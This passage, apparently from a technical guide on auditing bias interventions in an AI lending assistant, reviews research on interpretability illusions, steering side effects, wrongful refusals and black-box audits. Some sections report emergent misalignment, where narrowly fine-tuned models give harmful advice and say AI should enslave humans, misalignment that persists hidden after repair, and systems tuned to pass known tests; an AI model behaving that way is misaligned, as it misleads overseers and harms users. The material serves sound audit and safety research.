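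They make this argument using an example network from Makelov and colleagues. For an input *x*, the network computes three numbers, (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second to the third, so the output is *x*. The second number is always 0, so the output normally depends only on the third. Patching the third number from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. Patching along an equal mix of the first and second numbers instead gives (3, 2, 1). The output is also 5, but the change comes through the second number, which the network doesn't normally use.

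Wu and colleagues then apply the test for illusions to the third number. Removing its disconnected part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the change remains, so the test would reject the path the network actually uses.

The 20% figure depends on the choice of scale. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and stretching the remaining direction to that length returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues expected this rescaling to increase the loss, but it reduces it. The test still fails, because the misleading direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20%. The test therefore can't separate a real path from a false one in this network at either scale, and Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't enough by itself.

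They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching the direction in the feed-forward layer flipped only 4.2% of answers on a task where GPT-2 is right 91.6% of the time. They see rates of about 85% in their own work on another model, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% fall in the model's preference for the right name can mean very little. If a patch lowers the chance of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same.

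That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 clearly favoured the right name here, by about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% fall in the log odds leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, and three components with an effect of that size would be enough to reverse the answer. A better objection is that, in the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce that one answer.

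The two groups disagree more about terminology than about how GPT-2 behaves. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, their directions flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer, similar to the earlier results. Makelov and colleagues accept that whether a direction looks illusory or genuine can depend on how one divides up the network, and they recommend searching in the residual stream.

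For Vendor A, the risk depends on how it found its direction. If it subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, the result can't contain a dormant part, because the groups have the same average there. In the two-number example, subtraction gives a direction along the first number only, and neutralising it does nothing. The risk arises if the vendor instead searched for whichever direction closes the approval gap. Suppose the search finds the diagonal, and the vendor moves both groups to the midpoint along it. Applicants at (1, 0) move to (0.5, −0.5), and those at (−1, 0) move to (−0.5, 0.5). The second number was the same for both groups before the edit, and now it differs by 1. If the bias came from elsewhere in the assistant, this new difference might cancel it. The approval gap would then close even though the assistant was using ethnicity in two places.

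The auditor should therefore ask for the search procedure, patch the whole component as well as the direction, and measure how much of the effect remains without the disconnected part. Repeating the search after randomising the component's weights is also worthwhile. If the repeated search finds an equally effective direction, the original direction is not evidence about what the assistant learned.

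### Features from untrained models

Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, have had similar trouble with random weights. A good autoencoder should rebuild the activations accurately from a few features at a time, and people should be able to describe what each feature responds to. Because there are tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions, and test whether a model can use them to predict where each feature is active.

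In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained some autoencoders on the ordinary models and others on copies with random weights. For comparison, they also used a trained model whose input was noise, so that a word had no consistent representation. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder.

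In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones, but close to chance for the noise version. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that trained and random one-layer models were easy to tell apart.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it processes a given word the same way each time. In one untrained model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", though neither feature involved a learned idea. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by counting how many different words activated each feature. The later layers of trained models had features that responded to a wider range of words, such as terms about economic development, while features in random models responded to only one word or a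 few.

A high average score for feature descriptions doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found anything in a trained model, although it may have. If Vendor A cites a score of 0.9 for its descriptions, the auditor should ask for the score on a randomised copy of the assistant. A feature that responds only to particular surnames would score well on both the assistant and the copy, and it might miss every other sign of an applicant's ethnicity.

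### Random features as a baseline

Randomising the model tests whether the features depend on its training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead left the model unchanged and randomised the autoencoder.

The researchers first trained four types of autoencoder to recover known features from artificial data. The data had 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example. When all the features were equally common, three types captured about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every example, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as happens in real models, all four captured about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others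 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

Rare features may matter most in an audit. If only 2% of a bank's applicants belong to some ethnic group, an autoencoder could reconstruct the assistant's activations well and still have no feature for that group.

On real models, including Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had partly random parts. Some baselines came very close:

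| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from its features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For example, the last measure tests whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that people in Paris speak French.

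The strongest "random" baseline was only partly random. It started each feature at a random direction and let training move it by up to about 37 degrees. At that limit, the part of the new direction perpendicular to the original is 0.6 times the full length, which leaves a good deal of room for learning. When the directions were fixed, the share of variation captured fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training them does help. The evidence that random directions can match trained ones is stronger for predicting concepts, where fixed random directions matched an ordinary autoencoder at 0.70 in one setting.

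Chance explains that result, because these autoencoders had 73,728 features for Gemma, and among so many, a few will track almost any concept. If a meaningless feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing some test for ethnicity, about 74 will pass. Vendor A's feature therefore has to pass on new applications, and the auditor should compare it with the best feature from a random baseline on the same applications.

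Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on autoencoders. They suggest that a new method could answer that criticism by beating the random baselines by a wide margin. TopK's success on the simpler artificial data shows that the choice of method can matter a lot.

### Features that change with the random seed

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If the features belong to the model, two runs that differ only in the seed should find the same ones.

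Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature from one training run with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the pair's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. Across nine runs of the smaller autoencoder, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run.

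Features found in only one run often had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but the other run had no similar feature. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature would appear in another run. However, an older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results than TopK, and longer training increased the overlap between runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a full list of what the model uses.

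Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give the most detailed defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. This higher average doesn't contradict the 30% and 42% figures, since the models, sizes and matching rules were different.

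They then deleted features to see which ones mattered. Deleting stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions, than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

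The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they weren't pure noise. Similarly, the same position on a map can be described by distances north and east or by distances north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders often divide one shared region in different ways. When they pooled features from several runs and built a new autoencoder from the most stable ones, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as before.

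Other remedies from 2025 include tying features to examples in the data, combining several autoencoders, and training on text the model itself wrote. These all aim to make the features more repeatable, which an audit requires, but repeatability doesn't establish what a feature means.

The auditor can require repeatability, for example that Vendor A's feature reappear in all of 10 further runs. A feature with an even chance of reappearing in each run would pass about once in 1,000 attempts. Each autoencoder in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, so 10 runs on a model of that size would take about 120 hours. If only the surrounding region reappears, the vendor could edit the whole region and limit its claim to that.

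### Several explanations that all fit

Two runs of an autoencoder can both describe a model reasonably well, and the same is true of explanations in general. A simple example is a network that answers 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. There is more than one way to compute this:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both recipes always give the right answer, but their intermediate results can differ. When A and B are both 1, the two intermediate results are both 1 in the first recipe and both 0 in the second. An explanation of the network's mechanism should show which recipe the network follows.

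Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on this problem with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first good one. Many parts of the network could reproduce its answers perfectly on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal values and comparing the results with each algorithm's predictions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

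A perfect score on the usual tests therefore doesn't rule out a rival explanation. It isn't clear how far this applies to models with billions of weights, where nobody can test every possible explanation. A larger model has more places where a wrong explanation could seem to fit, but researchers can also test it on far more varied inputs.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to predict what the model will do or let people control the model. They also discuss stricter criteria, including requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

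The pragmatic view is probably good enough for much of an audit. Vendor A's effect claim needs no explanation, and its mechanism claim can hold if two accounts differ over which neurons carry information about ethnicity, but not if one of them says the edit removes information about neighbourhood instead. The auditor should list the rival explanations that would change their opinion, find cases where each predicts a different result, and test those cases. If nobody has named a rival, a good score shows only that one explanation fits.

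### Labelled concepts that carry extra information

If a developer fixes the list of concepts before training, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B's known concepts, nobody has to guess afterwards what a feature means. But a labelled concept can still carry hidden extra information, a problem called concept leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show that a model's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They trained one network to score each image on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network to judge from those two scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the correct scores were always 0 and the second network should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

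The scores ranged from 0 to 1, and small differences in them reflected the digit's appearance. A 9 might get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" than a 0, and this difference helps separate odd digits from even ones. Someone who saw only the labels might have concluded that being a 4 or a 5 was useful evidence about the other digits.

In a second experiment, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were yes. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model labels for only two of the concepts. The true values of those two concepts alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third decides the answer whenever the first two disagree. The model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two labeled concepts also encoded information about the third.

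The obvious remedies didn't fully prevent leakage. It occurred in the digit network even though the network had learned its concepts before it was trained to tell odd from even. Adding a spare, unlabelled slot for the third concept didn't work either, because the slot often failed to pick it up. Making the concepts uncorrelated also fell short, since uncorrelated numbers can still be related. For example, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely. Rounding every score to yes or no helped only partly, because a modest number of yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an input.

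*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of this kind of training. It describes two later remedies, among others. One is a side channel that lets the model use the original input as well as the concepts, so that its predictions depend less on extra information hidden in the concepts. The other is to model the inputs, concepts and answers together, which reduced leakage and improved predictions. Steerling-8B's discovered concepts and residual resemble a side channel, but given the result with the spare slot, their presence alone doesn't show that the labelled concepts are free of leakage.

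Leakage can also help whoever is building the model. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if the scores predict much better than the true labels do, the list of concepts is probably incomplete or badly defined, and an expert may be able to improve it.

An auditor can apply the earlier comparison with true values to one concept at a time. If an applicant's true postcode area predicts their ethnic group correctly 60% of the time and the model's "postcode" score does so 72% of the time, the score contains information besides the postcode.

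### A control for each illusion

Vendor A needs to pass only the controls that match its evidence. For instance, if it found its direction by subtracting averages, it doesn't need to show that its results hold across autoencoder seeds. Vendor B needs none of these controls because it makes no claim about mechanism.

| What looked convincing | Why it can mislead | Control to demand |
|---|---|---|
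| An explanation tool highlights sensible inputs | It may respond to the input and ignore the model | Run it on a copy with random weights |
| A neuron's strongest examples share a theme | The theme may belong to the dataset | Use other datasets and weaker examples |
| A simplified model agrees with the original | It may agree only on familiar inputs | Compare the two on unusual inputs |
| An edit works in the layer said to hold the concept | It may work in other layers too | Try the same edit elsewhere |
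| Patching a direction changes the answer | The patch may open an unused path | Patch the whole component, remove the disconnected part, and repeat the search with random weights |
| Features have accurate descriptions | Random models and random features can score nearly as well | Compare with both |
| A feature matches the concept | It may appear in only one training run | Retrain with at least 10 other seeds |
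| An explanation passes every test | A rival may pass them too | Name the rivals and test where they differ |
| Labelled concepts predict the answer | They may carry hidden information | Compare the model's scores with the true values |

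## Checking side effects and durability

Even if Vendor A's direction represents ethnicity and neutralising it closes the approval gap, the edit may have made the assistant worse at something else, or it may stop working when the bank updates the model next year. The auditor tests the selectivity and durability claims to rule out these problems.

### Fixing the list in advance

Before seeing any results, the auditor lists behaviours that the intervention shouldn't make worse and sets a limit for each. The lending assistant's pass marks already cover loans to past defaulters, gaps by sex and age, and invalid answers. The auditor might add a limit on how often the assistant misses a forged payslip. As in the effect test, the auditor runs the same inputs with and without the intervention.

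A fixed list of tests stops a vendor from reporting only the ones that went well, but a long list produces false alarms. If an edit has no side effects and each of 60 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three behaviours will seem to have changed. The auditor can correct for this statistically. As with the approval gap, the whole interval for each change has to lie within its limit, so "no significant change" isn't enough to pass.

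Strength matters too. Vendor A's edit moves activations towards the midpoint between two ethnic groups, and the auditor can vary how far it moves them. These results are invented:

| Distance moved towards the midpoint | Approval gap (points) | Rise in share of defaulters approved (points) | Growth in age gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
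| 100% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 125% | −1.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Only the 100% strength setting meets all three limits (1 point, 1 point and 0.5 points). At 125%, the edit overshoots and favours the other group. The auditor can plot the gap against each side effect, then compare two edits by the size of their side effects at the same gap. Vendor B's model has no strength setting, but if the vendor saved checkpoints during training, the auditor can plot the results from those instead.

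### Off-target effects of steering

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early test of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet. The company varied the strength of 29 features related to social bias and politics from −20 to 20. For every feature, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed fairly stable at strengths between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called a "sweet spot". Outside that range, the score fell sharply.

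Side effects appeared inside the sweet spot too. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Each label described the text that activated its feature, which was a poor guide to what happened when Anthropic amplified the feature. A feature for "multiple perspectives" had a useful broad effect, reducing all nine kinds of bias tested without lowering accuracy. The study used only 10 samples per question, so small differences mean little.

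Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They summarised side effects with one number:

side effects = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero, but this measure gives 10.

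When Siu and colleagues steered models against bias, the models closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, partly because they already scored well. The steering also changed how often two of the models made things up. In one model, reducing stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions could make it more willing to agree with toxic statements about the same kinds of groups. Whichever behaviour the researchers steered, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, while social behaviours such as flattering the user changed much more. A vendor that shows only that general ability held up has therefore left out the tests most likely to find a problem.

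*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough recent measurement. The researchers steered three open models at five strengths for each behaviour they could reliably steer, and another language model scored every reply on a fixed list of 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores as steering strength increased. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

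Steering along one direction can affect the behavior tied to another even if the two don't point the same way, so the common shortcut of comparing directions can't rule out side effects. Ong and colleagues found that such comparisons explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. They can't work in general because similarity is symmetric, while side effects can differ depending on which behavior is steered. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

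Their forecasting method correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be a rise or a fall in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method is useful for deciding what to test first, but too unreliable to replace testing. The AI judge's scores also call for some caution. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 headline behaviours.

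### Correcting only some concepts

Concept bottleneck models raise a different selectivity problem, because people are supposed to correct the models' concepts one at a time. Suppose a lending model subtracts debts from income and approves anyone with at least £18,000 left. It estimates an applicant's income at £35,000 and debts at £15,000, when the true figures are £30,000 and £10,000. The errors cancel, and the model correctly approves the application. If an officer corrects only the income, the model calculates that £15,000 is left and wrongly refers the application.

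In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often correcting only some of a model's concepts increases its error. Their models identified 200 species of bird from 50 labelled concepts and an unlabelled part that carried other information. The researchers corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and checked whether the average error at any point was higher than with no corrections.

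With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts made predictions worse on average. Training the models to do well once every concept was correct solved that problem, but predictions still got worse at some point in 91.2% of the correction orders. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increased the error reduced that share to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst increase by 92.6%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. Because the remaining increases were small, the 51.4% figure is less serious than it sounds.

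Verghese and colleagues also proved a limit on the defence of concept leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Even if the information about each concept stays in one place and the unlabelled part captures almost everything else, correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large damage. One reason is that the rest of the model may have learned to compensate for a concept's usual errors, and it keeps compensating after somebody fixes them. An auditor should therefore test the corrections officers will make, usually to one or two concepts.

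### Wrongful refusals

Interventions that reduce harmful answers often also make a model refuse harmless requests, which makes it less useful. The auditor therefore needs a set of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying refusal features made the model Phi-3 Mini refuse more safe prompts. Its factual recall and reasoning scores also fell, even though it refused none of the benchmark questions, so counting refusals alone would have missed part of the damage. Fine-tuning can raise or lower refusal rates. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Average refusal rates fell by 6.3 percentage points in one model and rose by 3.8 in another. Those averages mix different kinds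 of request, so an auditor should report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

The lending assistant's equivalent of a wrongful refusal is referring someone it should approve. The original pass marks for selectivity don't catch this, because an assistant that referred every applicant would approve no defaulters, show no gaps by sex or age, and give no invalid answers. The auditor should add a limit on such referrals. For example, among past borrowers who repaid, the share the assistant would refer may rise by at most 1 percentage point. If the assistant would have referred 2,000 of 10,000 such borrowers before Vendor B's training and 2,300 after it, the share rises by 3 points and Vendor B fails.

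### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also produced harmful or illegal advice in reply to ordinary questions, and statements that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

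Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They concluded that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered as well as their content.

The choice of questions strongly affects the rate. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the same research team had measured only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

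Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. One explanation is that models learn many kinds of character from their original training text, and that harmful examples strengthen a malicious one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found a "toxic persona" feature that could predict whether a model would become misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) steered single features in open models. This produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

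Nadaf identified a small set of "persona" directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Removing them throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from one model. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the harmful training examples. The trained model tended to give more malicious answers to closer prompts, and the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 settings. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. Malice showed no such relationship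 to distance when a prompt simply told a model to be evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before the training could predict alignment scores afterwards.

Both explanations may be partly right, since a malicious character could appear mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. An auditor can use Li and colleagues' result without choosing between the explanations. Ranking possible test inputs by their distance from the training examples is an easy way to decide which to test first.

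The auditor also needs more than one overall score. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including discrimination and deception, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in discriminatory answers from 10% to 28%, for example, is a shift of 0.2. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the usual eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. An auditor who used only those questions would have missed the change in discrimination.

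None of this suggests that Vendor B's model is malicious. Its training examples are corrections, and when Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, they found almost no shift. The risk would be greater if many of the 10,000 "corrective" answers were wrong, so the auditor should read a random sample of them as well as testing the model.

### New inputs

An edit that repairs some pairs and spoils others may also help on some kinds of input and backfire on others. Tan and colleagues (2024) and Braun and colleagues (2025), both cited by Ong and colleagues, found that steering can generalise unreliably across prompts. The auditor should therefore report, for each kind of input, how often the edit moved the probability of "approve" the wrong way.

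The size of the benefit can also depend on the test. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias and tuned them on one benchmark. Scores improved by 12.8% on that benchmark, 8.3% on a second and only 1% on a third. If Vendor A reports a result only on the kind of application it used to build its edit, the auditor should expect a smaller effect on other kinds.

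For the lending assistant, new inputs include loan types, languages and document formats that the vendor didn't use. Each needs its own result, because 8,000 English pairs are weak evidence about Polish applications. If the auditor tests only 50 Polish pairs and finds no difference within any of them, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 6%. Someone fluent should also check any translated pairs, since translation can add clues about ethnicity.

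A chatbot that behaves well in its first reply may not in its fiftieth, so an auditor should also measure the target behaviour at several points in long conversations. The lending assistant doesn't hold conversations, but its inputs can still be long, since some applicants attach a year of bank statements. The auditor can add the same harmless documents to both applications in a pair and check whether the gap returns as the applications get longer.

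### Later training

The bank may later fine-tune the assistant for an unrelated reason, such as teaching it to read a new form. To check whether the intervention would survive this, the auditor can fine-tune a copy on a typical batch of the bank's data and repeat the effect test. Researchers have found that people who try to remove a model's safeguards often succeed, so anyone claiming durability should state whether the claim covers deliberate attempts.

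A change made by training can look more permanent than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and make it resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the repaired model became misaligned again. If Vendor B's corrective examples are all longer than ordinary ones, the auditor should repeat the durability test with examples of matching length.

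### Removed or hidden

Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment in a misaligned model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that such repairs can be incomplete. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard questions, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned when the prompt asked for a format like that of the original coding tasks.

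That rate is low, and the repair clearly helped a lot. Mixing harmless examples into the harmful training data worked less well. With 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time in the coding format. An auditor who knows what data caused a problem should include test inputs that resemble that data. For Vendor B, these would be applications in the style of the old loan files from which the assistant learned its bias.

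The same doubt applies to unlearning, which is training or editing meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information or may only have stopped expressing it. Nadaf's experiments provide indirect evidence, since they studied a tendency rather than knowledge. Three edits to a misaligned model's weights all left the tendency in place. After the sharpest edit, the tendency reappeared at the same steering strength as before, and about 97% of the internal structure behind it had re-formed in the region the edit had cleared.

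An auditor can test whether a model has kept supposedly removed knowledge by retraining it on part of that knowledge and asking about the rest. Suppose a vendor says it removed 200 unrelated facts about former customers. The auditor trains a copy of the model on 100 of them and asks about the other 100. If the model now answers many of those correctly, it had kept the information, because the retraining could not have supplied it. The auditor should also test a model that never saw any of the facts, in case some are easy to guess.

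### When the weights change

Vendor A's edit can keep running after the model's weights change but no longer be effective. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the two ethnic groups averaged (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the edit moved every applicant's first coordinate to 2. Suppose that further training changes the averages to (3, 2) and (1, 1). The edit still sets the first coordinate to 2, so the groups now average (2, 2) and (2, 1), which differ in the second coordinate. The logs would show the correct value, and the presence check would pass. Only a new effect test, or a new probe on the edited activations, would reveal the problem.

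Vendor B's change is part of the weights, so it is present in every copy and carries over to any later version the bank trains from them. Later training may weaken it, though, and the auditor can't detect this by checking a single setting. The change also won't carry over if the bank replaces the model with another supplier's. Vendor B would then have to repeat its corrective training, while Vendor A would have to find a new direction, which is usually quicker. The auditor should treat either result as a new intervention.

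### A retest schedule for the lending assistant

Regular tests should detect gradual changes, and specific events should trigger extra tests, as in the ongoing monitoring that bank supervisors recommend. The numbers below are invented, except for the 5-point fall in general ability, the threshold at which Domingues and colleagues flag a result as possibly due to lost ability.

| Trigger | What the auditor runs | Threshold |
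|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 2,000 new pairs and 500 fixed pairs | The original limits on the gap and on differing pairs |
| Any further training of the model | Effect and selectivity tests before launch; for Vendor A, also a new direction, midpoint and mechanism test | All the original pass marks |
| A different underlying model | Every test, as for a new intervention | All the original pass marks |
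| New prompt, compression or serving software | The 500 fixed pairs; for Vendor A, also the presence check | A full effect test if more than 15 pairs change |
| New language, document type or loan product | At least 2,000 pairs of the new kind before launch | The original limits, applied to that kind alone |
| A warning sign in live use | The quarterly test, immediately | The referral rate moves by more than 2 points in a month, or invalid answers reach 1 in 1,000 |
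| General ability falls by more than 5 points | Effect and selectivity tests | All the original pass marks |

A quarterly test of 2,000 pairs will sometimes be inconclusive, as in the earlier example, where the measured gap was 0.5 points but the interval reached 1.2. The auditor then tests another 6,000 new pairs. If the larger test also fails to meet the limits, the bank sends every application to a human officer until the vendor's fix passes a test on new pairs.

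The 500 fixed pairs, which the vendor never sees, help locate the cause. If the assistant's recommendations on them haven't changed but it fails on the new pairs, the applications have probably changed. If it does worse than before on the fixed pairs, something in the system has changed, even if nobody reported an update.

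## How much access an auditor needs

The quarterly tests of the lending assistant need only inputs and outputs, but a new mechanism test for Vendor A needs the model's activations. Developers are often unwilling to share those, and people who audit algorithms disagree about how much an auditor loses without them.

### Five objections to black-box audits

Casper and colleagues list five weaknesses of audits that rely on inputs and outputs alone. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her own company, responds in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) on her blog, mathbabe. She accepts three but says they don't matter for an audit, and she rejects the other two.

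The first objection is that a model has so many possible inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests have missed jailbreaks and backdoors for this reason. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get to see how the system treated actual people. For a harm as common as biased lending, such records are probably better evidence than invented prompts. But a new intervention has no historical data, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered won't appear in the records. Real applicants also differ in income and debts, not just ethnicity, so the auditor still needs matched pairs to test the effect claim.

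Casper and colleagues also object that black-box access prevents auditors from studying parts of a system separately. O'Neil agrees, but says an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. That is enough to detect a harm but not to verify a presence claim. Suppose the bank has added a filter that evens out approval rates by adjusting the final recommendations. The approval gap would stay closed even if Vendor A's edit had never run, and an auditor who could query only the whole system might credit the edit with closing it.

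Casper and colleagues disagree with O'Neil most about whether an auditor needs to examine a system's reasoning. They warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them and nothing else. O'Neil says an auditor doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. She is right about Vendor B, which makes no claim about how its system works internally. But Vendor A has chosen to make a claim about its model's internals, and no number of even-handed recommendations can confirm it.

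The last two objections are that black-box explanations are often unreliable and that black-box tests give little help in fixing problems. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense anyway, but a US lender can't take that view because it has to give refused applicants accurate reasons. O'Neil answers the second objection better, arguing that someone paid to fix problems has an incentive to find fixable ones. An auditor who helped Vendor A repair its edit would have a similar conflict of interest when judging the repair.

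O'Neil's approach tells a bank whether its system is treating people badly. To find out whether an intervention is responsible for an improvement, the auditor also has to compare two versions of the system, but this doesn't always require looking inside them. Charnock and colleagues count earlier versions of a model, and the ability to switch its safety filters on and off, as forms of black-box access. The minimum access therefore depends on the claim:

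| Claim | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Code, settings and logged activations | Hashes of the weights on the bank's servers |
| Effect | Queries with the edit on and off | Queries to the models before and after training, and to one trained on neutral examples |
| Mechanism | Weights and activations | No claim to test |
| Selectivity | Queries with the edit on and off | Queries to the models before and after training |
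| Durability | Repeated queries, plus fine-tuning if the claim covers later training | The same |

An auditor with only black-box access has to trust that switching the intervention off actually disables it, so the result for the effect claim depends on evidence for the presence claim.

### Fragile assurance

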